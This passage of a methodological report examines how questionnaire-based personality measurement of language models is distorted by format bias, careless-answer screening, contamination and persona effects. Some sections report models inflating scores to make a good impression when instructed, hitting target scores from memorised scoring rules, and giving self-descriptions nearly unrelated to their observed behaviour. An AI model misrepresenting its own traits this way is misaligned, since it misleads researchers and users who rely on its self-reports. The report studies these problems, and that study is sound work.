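Personas could also create clusters, because a language model might follow a persona's description when it is relevant to the items and default to one option when it is not. Prompt variants can divide answers even more sharply. A model that answers sensibly when options are numbered but always picks "A" when they are lettered produces two groups with nothing in between. But the researcher knows which answer sheets used letters and can compare the two formats directly, without a latent class.

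The way to settle the matter for a given data set is to make the mixture compete with a continuous model, and not only with a model that assumes no bias at all. For ten items with five options each, the candidates are:

| Model | Free parameters | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One class, trait only | 50 | No bias |
| One class, trait and bias | 51 | Everyone has some bias |
| Two classes | 56 | A sheet has either a trait or a bias |
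| Two classes, with bias in the attentive class | 57 | A separate careless group, and some bias in everyone else |

With 500 independent sheets, the ordinary two-class model has a better BIC than the one-class model with bias only if its log-likelihood is at least 15.5 higher. If its BIC is better than the trait-only model's but worse than that of the one-class model with bias, the second class was only a substitute for differences of degree. The last model in the table would suit a panel in which a few language models are constant and the others lie on a continuum.

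A plot of each model's trait estimate against its bias estimate gives a rougher check. Two pure classes form a cross, because attentive answer sheets lie along the trait axis and careless ones along the bias axis. A continuum also fills the space between the arms. The squared trait and squared bias correlate at −.20 for two noiseless classes of equal size, and at zero for a normal continuum. Detecting a correlation this small takes roughly 200 models.

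The limits of the answer scale complicate this check. Averages must fall between 1 and 5, so the sizes of the trait and bias estimates cannot add up to more than 2 points. A model with a bias of 2 must therefore have a trait estimate at the midpoint, and this constraint alone can make a continuum look more like a cross.

### The factor model for the attentive class

The one-factor model failed in the human samples of Arias and colleagues, but removing a few answer sheets made it fit, which suggested that the theory of the trait was right. When a factor model fails for language models, the theory may be wrong.

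Early attempts at factor analysis of language models' answers often failed. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared about 400 runs from each of three GPT models with answers from 365 people. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so its answers could not be factor-analyzed. On a questionnaire about dark personality traits, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were too weakly correlated to contain a common factor. On a general personality inventory, the analysis of GPT-3.5 gave correlations above 1 between traits, which is impossible, and the analysis of GPT-4 never reached a solution.

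These results are weaker evidence than they seem. The expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately, with a CFI of .75. The study also treated each language model as a population and its runs as members, so it could not show whether differences between models follow the human pattern.

Studies with personas had more success. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports that most loadings for GPT-3.5 were below .50. With generic personas, GPT-4's loadings resembled people's on four of five traits, but all except one of its neuroticism loadings were below .40. Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, found that none of six language models reproduced the four dimensions of a humour styles questionnaire.

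Current models do better, but the factor structure of their answers still differs from that of human answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, had 47 language models answer 68 workplace items as the same 100 Lithuanian employees, based on profiles with details such as age, position and sector. They compared the models' loadings with those of a human reference sample using Tucker's φ, which is 1 when two sets of loadings have the same pattern and should be at least .85 for a fair match. The median language model reached .82. The real answers of the 100 employees reached .97, partly because these people belonged to the reference sample.

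The personas' answers were also too uniform. A single dimension accounted for 49% of the variance in the median language model's data, compared with 33% among the same 100 people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, an earlier audit of 37 models by the same researchers, ten models matched the human structure of a work-engagement questionnaire no better than chance. Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them examples of real people's answers closed the gap between their answers and the human data.

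The 2026 audit included 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for every point on the answer scale instead of text. Their probabilities, averaged over all personas, came close to the human answer frequencies, but their factor structures were worse, with φ between .39 and .79. A persona's profile mostly raised or lowered all its answers together and had little effect specific to any one trait. Such answers can depend on item content, since a favourable profile leads to favourable answers, and still fit the human factor model badly.

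#### When denying experience looks like bias

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for structure in language models' answers. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and computed one score per questionnaire from the pattern of answers. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores. Its correlation with 32 of the 45 scores was above .50 in absolute value, on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

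The researchers attribute part of this component to how readily a model claims to have inner experiences, and part to socially desirable answering. Items that human raters judged to be about inner life tended to have higher correlations with the component, while socially desirable items tended to have lower ones. Items about emotional overwhelm and friendship at work correlated positively with the component, and items about impulsivity and loneliness correlated negatively. A preference for high or low answers would move all items in the same direction, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

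The raters' judgements explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so format bias may also contribute. The component correlated at .864 with a score built from items on which models disagreed less when told to answer as a typical human. This correlation is partly circular, because the component and the score use the same neutral answers.

If models differ in this way, a two-class screen will misclassify some of them. Suppose a model disagrees with both "I feel relaxed among strangers" and "I feel nervous among strangers" on the grounds that it has no feelings. The trait formula puts it at the midpoint, and the bias formula scores it as strongly biased toward low answers. The screen would flag these answers as careless even though both are based on the items' content.

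Letting the classes differ more freely does not solve this. In *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, Wallin and Huang (2026) developed a model that finds groups for whom some items work differently, even when neither the groups nor the items are specified in advance. The model requires most items to work alike in every group, but careless answering changes how all items work.

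A narrow scale is safer than a broad one. For the six adjectives, the attentive class requires only the assumptions that words such as "talkative" and "silent" are opposites and that one trait connects the three pairs. A model that covers 68 items and 12 subscales requires far more assumptions, and each additional one could make a content-driven answer sheet look careless.

### Independent respondents

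Repeated runs and personas violate the BIC's assumption that respondents are independent. For example, when Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė sent 100 requests without a profile, the deterministic decision models returned the same 68 answers every time.

Checking for duplicate rows does not solve the problem, because rows can differ slightly and still add almost no information beyond a single row. One of the decision models, Jev 1.13, gave 99 different answer sheets in response to the 100 identical requests, but the variance among them was only 2% of the variance between respondents when the model received profiles.

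Models from the same developer can score very differently. On the component that Plisiecki and colleagues identified, scores ran from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored lowest, at −10.34, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 13 points apart. Treating each developer as one respondent would therefore discard real differences that resampling whole models keeps.

### Alternatives to removing sheets

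If bias is a matter of degree, correcting for it seems more sensible than discarding the answer sheets that show it. Several methods do this, but each misses some forms of it.

#### A factor for bias

In the random-intercept factor model, as in the equation of Meyer and colleagues, every respondent has a trait and a constant tendency towards high or low answers. Unlike in that equation, each item has its own loading and average. This model is the continuous alternative proposed above.

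In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021) simulated questionnaires with equal numbers of positively and negatively worded items. They made 40% of the respondents inconsistent by giving them wrong answers to between 10% and 50% of the items. The random-intercept model fitted almost perfectly at every level of inconsistency, while the CFI of the ordinary one-factor model fell to .51 when half the items had wrong answers.

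The better fit did not lead to better scores. The researchers correlated each model's trait scores with the same respondents' scores from before the errors were added. Under carelessness, the average correlation was .90 for the random-intercept model and .93 for the ordinary one. For inconsistent respondents with errors on half the items, the correlations were .01 and .19, respectively. Both models recovered the consistent respondents' scores perfectly.

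The problem arose because the simulated careless respondents answered reverse-keyed items as if they were forward-keyed. An outgoing person who should have answered 5, 4, 5 to the forward-keyed adjectives and 1, 2, 1 to the reverse-keyed ones would answer 5, 4, 5 to both. The trait and bias formulas then give a trait estimate of 3 and a bias estimate of 1.67. The bias estimate now contains all of the person's extraversion, so removing the bias also removes the extraversion.

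A general tendency to agree, which is closer to the bias of language models, reduced accuracy less, and both models recovered the scores with an average correlation of .95. The extra factor did not help because an ordinary average on a balanced scale already cancels most of a constant bias. Similarly, in data from 329 Chilean students, adding the factor to a scale about effort in studying lowered the RMSEA from .093 to .021, but the trait predicted the students' grades no better than before (.37 against .38).

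#### Subtracting the estimated bias

The trait formula of Meyer and colleagues is itself a correction, since it gives the forward- and reverse-keyed halves equal weight. It changes the score when a scale is unbalanced. For example, on a scale with eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, a model with a trait of 3.5 and a bias of +1 averages 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 3.5 on the reverse-keyed ones, or 2.5 after recoding. Its ordinary score is 4.1, and its corrected score is 3.5.

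*Machine individuality* provides some evidence that real information can remain after such a correction. The researchers removed the consensus and each model's general lean from ratings of words, then tried to predict a model's remaining deviations on one dimension, such as morality. The model's own deviations on the other 13 dimensions predicted them 1.74 to 3.43 times as well as other models' deviations did. This analysis requires every model to rate the same items, preferably several times. It also used judgements of words, which may be more stable than a language model's descriptions of itself.

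Subtracting the bias cannot recover information lost when the bias pushes answers past the end of the scale. With a bias of 1.5 points, the trait estimate can only lie between 2.5 and 3.5, however strong the underlying tendency is. If all the items are forward-keyed, there is no bias estimate to subtract.

#### Estimating the engaged population

Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, avoids describing careless answers at all. The method assumes that the distribution of scale scores is

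P = (1 − ε) × P_engaged + ε × Q

where ε is the unknown share of careless respondents and Q can have any shape. The analyst specifies only the form of the engaged distribution and some prior expectations, for example about how common carelessness is. The result is an estimate for the engaged population, such as its average conscientiousness. The method flags nobody, so it cannot say whether a particular language model's score is usable.

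The method works best when careless answers are concentrated on a few scores. Constant answers on a balanced scale meet this condition because they all produce the midpoint score. Careless answers that are more spread out are harder to separate from engaged ones. When the prior treats all shapes of Q alike, the method favours the engaged distribution that requires the smallest careless share. Kim proves that the distance between this distribution and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most twice the careless share (2ε). With 10% careless respondents, the limit is .20. With 50% or more, the limit reaches 1 and rules out nothing, so the method could mistake the biased majority for the engaged population. The method also assumes that respondents are independent.

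*Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) presents a related method that estimates a factor model from categorical answers while limiting the influence of answers that fit the model badly. The method treats careless answers as contamination of otherwise good data, so it faces the same difficulty when most answers are contaminated.

### When to drop a sheet, correct it or report no score

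No study has validated a decision rule for language models. The rule below uses the checks described so far, and a flag from the mixture model is only a reason to run them. The rule requires a balanced scale that each language model has completed in both option orders, and some pairs of opposites from outside the scale.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The same clear trait appears in both option orders | Correct for bias; report the trait and the bias |
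| The trait is near the midpoint, but pairs of opposites receive opposite answers | Report a score near the average |
| The trait is near the midpoint, and opposites receive the same answers | Report no score |
| The two option orders give different traits | Report no score |
| The bias is larger than 1.5 points | Report no score |
| A few personas or runs fail, and the language model's other sheets pass | Drop those sheets and report which ones |
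| Most of a language model's sheets fail | Report no score, but keep the model in the results table |

How large a difference must be to count depends on the noise. If single answers have a random error of one point, a balanced 60-item scale measures the trait with a standard error of .13 in each order. The difference between the two orders then has a standard error of .18, so a gap of more than about .36, or two standard errors, is unlikely to be chance. By the same rule, a clear trait should be at least .26 from the midpoint in both orders. Researchers who have repeated runs can use the noise they observe instead of these figures. The limit of 1.5 points for the bias is a convention, chosen because it leaves only half a point on either side for the trait.

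A row of 3s is classed as "no score" even though it could be a sincere neutral answer, because neither reversal nor pairs of opposites can distinguish a sincere neutral answer from a habit of picking the middle option.

Dropping an answer sheet does the least harm when the same language model has completed many others, but even then the dropped personas may have something in common. If a model gives a fixed answer mainly for personas with short descriptions, screening leaves mostly the personas that the researcher described in detail. Listing the dropped sheets by persona shows whether this has happened.

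#### What happens when whole models disappear

Removing entire language models changes the makeup of the panel, because the models that remain differ from those that leave. In the data of Meyer and colleagues, the average bias was about twice as large in open models as in proprietary ones, so a screen will remove more of the open ones. Suppose that the true trait averages 3.8 among the 10 proprietary models and 3.2 among the 46 open ones, and that the screen removes 4 proprietary models and 38 open ones. The proprietary share of the panel then rises from 18% to 43%, and the average trait rises from 3.31 to 3.46, even though no model has changed.

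Second, the screen selects on the trait itself. A rule that removes every sheet with more bias than trait keeps models with a pronounced trait and removes those near the midpoint, even when both have the same bias. In the continuum with 85% bias, the traits of the remaining quarter have a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of the full panel. A researcher who looked only at the remaining models would conclude that language models have stronger and more varied personalities than they do.

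A study should therefore state how many models received no score, break that number down by developer and size, and present the corrected trait estimates for all models next to the results for the models that passed. If 42 of 56 models have no score and the other 14 average 3.46, the average for the whole panel could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.6, so the study can describe those 14 models but not language models in general.

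## Distortions that pass the screen

The mixture models in this report detect careless answer sheets mainly from contradictions between answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items. If something other than the trait raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers those to reverse-keyed ones, the sheet contains no contradiction, and the models attribute the distortion to the trait.

Suppose a language model answers the six adjectives with 3, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, forward-keyed items first. Its trait estimate is 3.33 and its bias is 0. Under the worked example of the 2020 model, its careless probability is .08. The researcher then tells it to make a good impression. People generally regard extraversion as desirable, so each forward-keyed answer rises by a point and each reverse-keyed answer falls by a point. The trait estimate rises to 4.33 and the bias stays at 0, but the careless probability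 drops to .001. A screen that removes the sheets most likely to be careless would therefore remove the original answers before the distorted ones.

### Answers that make a good impression

Psychologists use the term "socially desirable responding" for answers chosen to make a good impression. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* measured it in nine GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 models. Each model played 50 invented people with randomly drawn positions on five personality traits. As each person, the model rated 60 statements on a seven-point scale twice, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to give a really good impression.

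The researchers estimated trait scores with an IRT model and divided the average shift between the two instructions by the standard deviation of the shifts. In all 45 combinations of model and trait, scores moved significantly in the desirable direction, towards lower neuroticism and higher scores on the other four traits. This measure can make the shifts look larger than they are, because even a small shift produces a large value if it affects every persona equally.

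To reduce the effect, the researchers presented the same 60 statements as 30 pairs. Each pair combined two different traits but was closely matched on desirability, and the model indicated on a seven-point scale which statement was more accurate. The scoring model gives each statement a strength u, which is the persona's trait level times the statement's discrimination. The probability of an answer of k or higher, towards the right-hand statement, is

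P(k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp[−((u_right − u_left)/√2 − κₖ)])

where κₖ is a threshold for that pair. If the wish to look good adds the same amount to both strengths, it cancels in the subtraction. Only four of the 45 shifts remained significant with this format.

The pairs recovered the personas' assigned traits somewhat less well, although most correlations stayed at .50 or above. Part of this loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the desirability ratings and took the test, so the matching may suit them better than other models, though the researchers compared the ratings with human norms.

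Pairing statements cancels a general bias toward high ratings, but it can introduce a bias toward the left or right statement. A researcher can detect this bias by swapping the sides.

This experiment shows how far scores can move when a prompt asks for a good impression, but it doesn't measure how much they move under ordinary prompts. The evidence on that is mixed. In Meyer and colleagues' study, the trait estimates of the 56 models clustered near the midpoint, which makes a strong shift toward desirable answers unlikely. By contrast, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* that eight open models tended to score high on values and traits such as benevolence and agreeableness, and low on power and neuroticism.

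### Questionnaires that models recognise

Standard inventories are widely available online, so language models' training data probably includes their items and scoring rules. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four inventories of personality, values, moral foundations and dark traits.

| Task | Average result | GPT-5 |
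|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing keyword of an item | 41% correct | 79% correct |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | .95 | 1.00 |
| Give the official score of each answer option | off by 0.33 points | off by 0.02 |
| Choose the answer that produces a given score | off by 0.44 points | off by 0.11 |

In the last task, the target was the minimum, middle or maximum score. A model that always chose the middle of a five-point scale would be off by 1.33 points on average, so most models clearly used the scoring rules. The models rarely reproduced items word for word, partly because some refused for copyright reasons.

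A model with a target score of 4 on extraversion answers 4 to "talkative" and 2 to "silent". Its answers would also pass a retest, a reversed option order, and a check with paraphrases and opposites, because the target stays the same in all of them.

However, Han and colleagues told the models which score to produce, so their results show that models have this ability but not that they use it when a researcher simply asks for a self-description. Naming the right trait is also weak evidence of memorisation, since anyone who understands the word "forgiving" can guess that it indicates agreeableness. Song and colleagues found that a program that only compares the meanings of texts could match 77% to 81% of items in established questionnaires to the right trait or value.

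The exact wording of an item does not seem to affect models' answers much. Jung and colleagues reworded the items of three tests without changing their meaning, and most of the 17 models they tested kept their answers about as consistent as 150 people did. But paraphrasing an item usually leaves the trait it measures as easy to recognise as before.

Song and colleagues therefore rewrote 84 items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the 44-item personality inventory, traits explained 49% of the variation between the original items but only 24% between the rewritten ones, where chance would give about 9%. On a values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Some of the consistency on the personality inventory therefore depended on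 obvious wording, though the indirect versions may also be poorer items, which people would answer less consistently too.

Training to follow instructions may strengthen the effect. In four pairs of models with and without such training, the trained models answered the original values items more consistently (61% against 42%), but both groups were equally consistent on the rewritten items (45%). With only four pairs, this evidence is suggestive at best.

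### One tendency behind many questionnaires

A distortion can also affect many traits at once. The component that Plisiecki and colleagues identified accounts for 47.1% of the variance between 50 models across 45 questionnaires, and the next component accounts for 12.0%. If the questionnaire scores were unrelated, the largest component in a data set of this size would account for only about 8%. These percentages describe variance in one summary score per questionnaire, not in individual answers.

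The researchers call it the "Pinocchio dimension" and attribute it partly to claims of inner experience and partly to socially desirable answering. In a regression with six rated item properties as predictors, desirability had a larger standardised coefficient than inner-life content (−.41 against .23). One explanation they suggest is that developers train models to be agreeable but not to present themselves as human, though they note that models from the same developer differ widely, which makes a deliberate policy less likely.

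Whether a screen detects this tendency depends on the wording of the reverse-keyed items. A model that denies having feelings disagrees with both "relaxed" and "nervous", which looks like bias, as the previous section showed. But on an empathy scale, the same model can disagree with the forward-keyed item "I feel other people's sadness" and agree with the reverse-keyed item "Other people's sadness leaves me unmoved". Its answers are then consistent, so it passes the screen and appears to have little empathy, while a model that claims to have feelings appears empathic.

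To investigate, the researchers also asked the models the questions again, telling them to answer as a typical human. Disagreement between models shrank most on items about topics like mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, which fits the idea that the models had differed in what they would claim about themselves. The instruction may also have prompted conventional answers.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

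Contreras tested whether consistent self-descriptions match behaviour. Twenty-five models described their own habits on five scales, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least .93. Each model then responded five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests that left room to be, for example, wordy or cautious. Three language models rated the 2,500 responses, each skipping those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

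| Scale | Self-description and human ratings | Human and language-model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

Human and language-model raters agreed fairly well on how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions were nearly unrelated to the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity is a partial exception, though its confidence interval is wide (−.18 to .70). Self-described verbosity also hardly predicted word count (.12).

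Each of these correlations is imprecise with only 25 models, but their average has a narrower interval, from −.07 to .18. Correcting for unreliability raised the correlation for verbosity to .71 but left the other four between −.18 and .26, so noise in the measures does not explain the result.

Validating self-descriptions against language-model judges could hide the problem. On the responsiveness scale, which resembles a general description of a good assistant, self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only at .18 with human ratings.

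Song and colleagues measured behaviour differently, using 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. Earlier ratings by 681 people had linked many of these replies to values or personality traits. For each of their eight models, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each reply, then ranked the values and traits by the average log-probability of the replies linked to them.

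Two questionnaires on the same subject produced similar rankings, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for personality. Questionnaire rankings correlated at only .11 to .31 with rankings based on a model's preferences among replies. A ranking of five personality traits is very coarse, but the same gap appears in the rankings of ten values. Somebody else wrote the replies, so a model's preferences among them may differ from what it would write itself.

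Personas widened the gap between the models' questionnaire answers and their reply preferences. When the researchers told models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an older or right-wing one, the changes in their questionnaire answers resembled real differences in the European Social Survey, with average similarities of .60 and .47 on a scale from −1 to 1. The changes in their reply preferences did not (−.03). A persona can therefore produce convincing questionnaire answers without making the model's replies resemble those of the group it represents.

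#### Studies with better results

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), later published in a peer-reviewed journal as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, reports more favourable results. It tested 18 models and found that some gave reliable and valid personality scores under specific prompts, with stronger evidence for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. Jung and colleagues count eight successful models and point out that the study used persona descriptions to create its sample. Its results are therefore better evidence that questionnaires can measure an assigned personality than that they can measure a model's default one.

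Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, argue that broad personality traits are a poor test because even in people they predict specific behaviour only weakly. They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific behaviours, such as taking risks in a card game, and then measured those behaviours. For each model, they correlated self-reports with behaviour across about 54 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt.

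| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Giving in to others' opinions | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk in a card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

The table shows one self-report measure per task. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing on the first three tasks, with correlations of at most .07. When the researchers pooled all their measures for these tasks, the correlation with behaviour in the same conversation was .40, about as high as in studies of people. But the questionnaire can influence later behaviour in the same conversation. In separate conversations, only two of the 11 models (Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B) kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that models reporting a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes stereotyped more.

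These findings are compatible with those of Contreras, who compared different models, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared different settings of the same model. A questionnaire could show that a new system prompt made one model more honest about its confidence and still be useless for ranking 25 models by honesty.

### Survey respondents who look plausible

Researchers who want language models to replace survey participants need more than individually consistent answer sheets, because they analyse the relationships between answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, 37 models answered the 68 workplace items using the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees from a sample of 263. For 31 of the models, the researchers checked two scales that contain both forward- and reverse-keyed items. In all 31, the raw answers to the two kinds of item correlated negatively, as they should if the answers follow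 content.

A simple classifier could nevertheless tell the models' sheets from the employees' almost perfectly. Its median score was .99 on a scale where .50 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Several differences would affect a researcher's conclusions:

| Measure | Employees | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of one respondent's answers (standard deviation, in points) | 1.19 | 0.79 |
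| Pairs of subscales too strongly related to count as distinct | 33% | 67% |
| Effect of attitudes to change on performance through engagement | .16 | .42 (median) |
| Share of variance in new employees' performance predicted (R²) | .28 | −.14 (average) |

The models avoided the ends of the scale and used the midpoint more often than people did. The negative R² means a regression fitted to a typical model's answers predicted real employees' performance worse than assuming everyone was average. The pooled answers also had significant indirect effects on four of seven paths for which the human data showed none.

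A statistical simulation without a language model did as well as the best of the 37 language models. The researchers fitted it to the answers of the other 163 employees, matching how often they chose each answer and how the items correlated. It scored .82 on an overall similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with .81 for the best language model and .89 for the real answers of the same 100 people.

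The models reproduced the direction of many relationships. In all 37 models, personas of managers scored higher than those of other employees on every overall scale, as in the human data. When the researchers changed only the job position in a profile, the answers moved by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 in the human data. The researchers consider such data good enough for a pilot study that only needs the direction of an effect. But removing inconsistent personas would not make the remaining ones use the whole scale or separate the subscales properly.

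### Where screening could change the results

Response bias can hide a real relationship between questionnaire scores and behaviour. If a share s of the variance in scores comes from bias that is unrelated to the behaviour, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(1 − s). On a scale with only forward-keyed items and a bias share of 85%, a true correlation of .40 would appear as .15. Screening or correcting the scores could recover some of the lost correlation, though correcting them would require reverse-keyed items.

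Screening is unlikely to correct the self-descriptions in Contreras's study, because the final scales showed little difference between forward- and reverse-keyed items. It would probably keep most of the 25 models and leave the gap between what they report and what they do.

Screening could more easily change the results of Jung and colleagues. Their tests of sexism, racism and morality correlated with one another roughly as expected (.47 between sexism and racism, for example), but correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. Models with low sexism scores, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, could still describe women in reference letters with stereotypical words like "warm". Some smaller models, however, answered very inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test when the researchers reversed the options.

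Such models could create a negative correlation by themselves. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on racism but give more racially biased housing advice. If format bias kept the small models' scores near the middle of the scale while the large models firmly rejected racist statements, the small models would look more racist than they were. Repeating the analysis without the models that fail a reversal check would test this explanation. But it would leave fewer than the original 16 models, and even with 16, an unrelated test and task would produce correlations beyond ±.25 about a third of the time.
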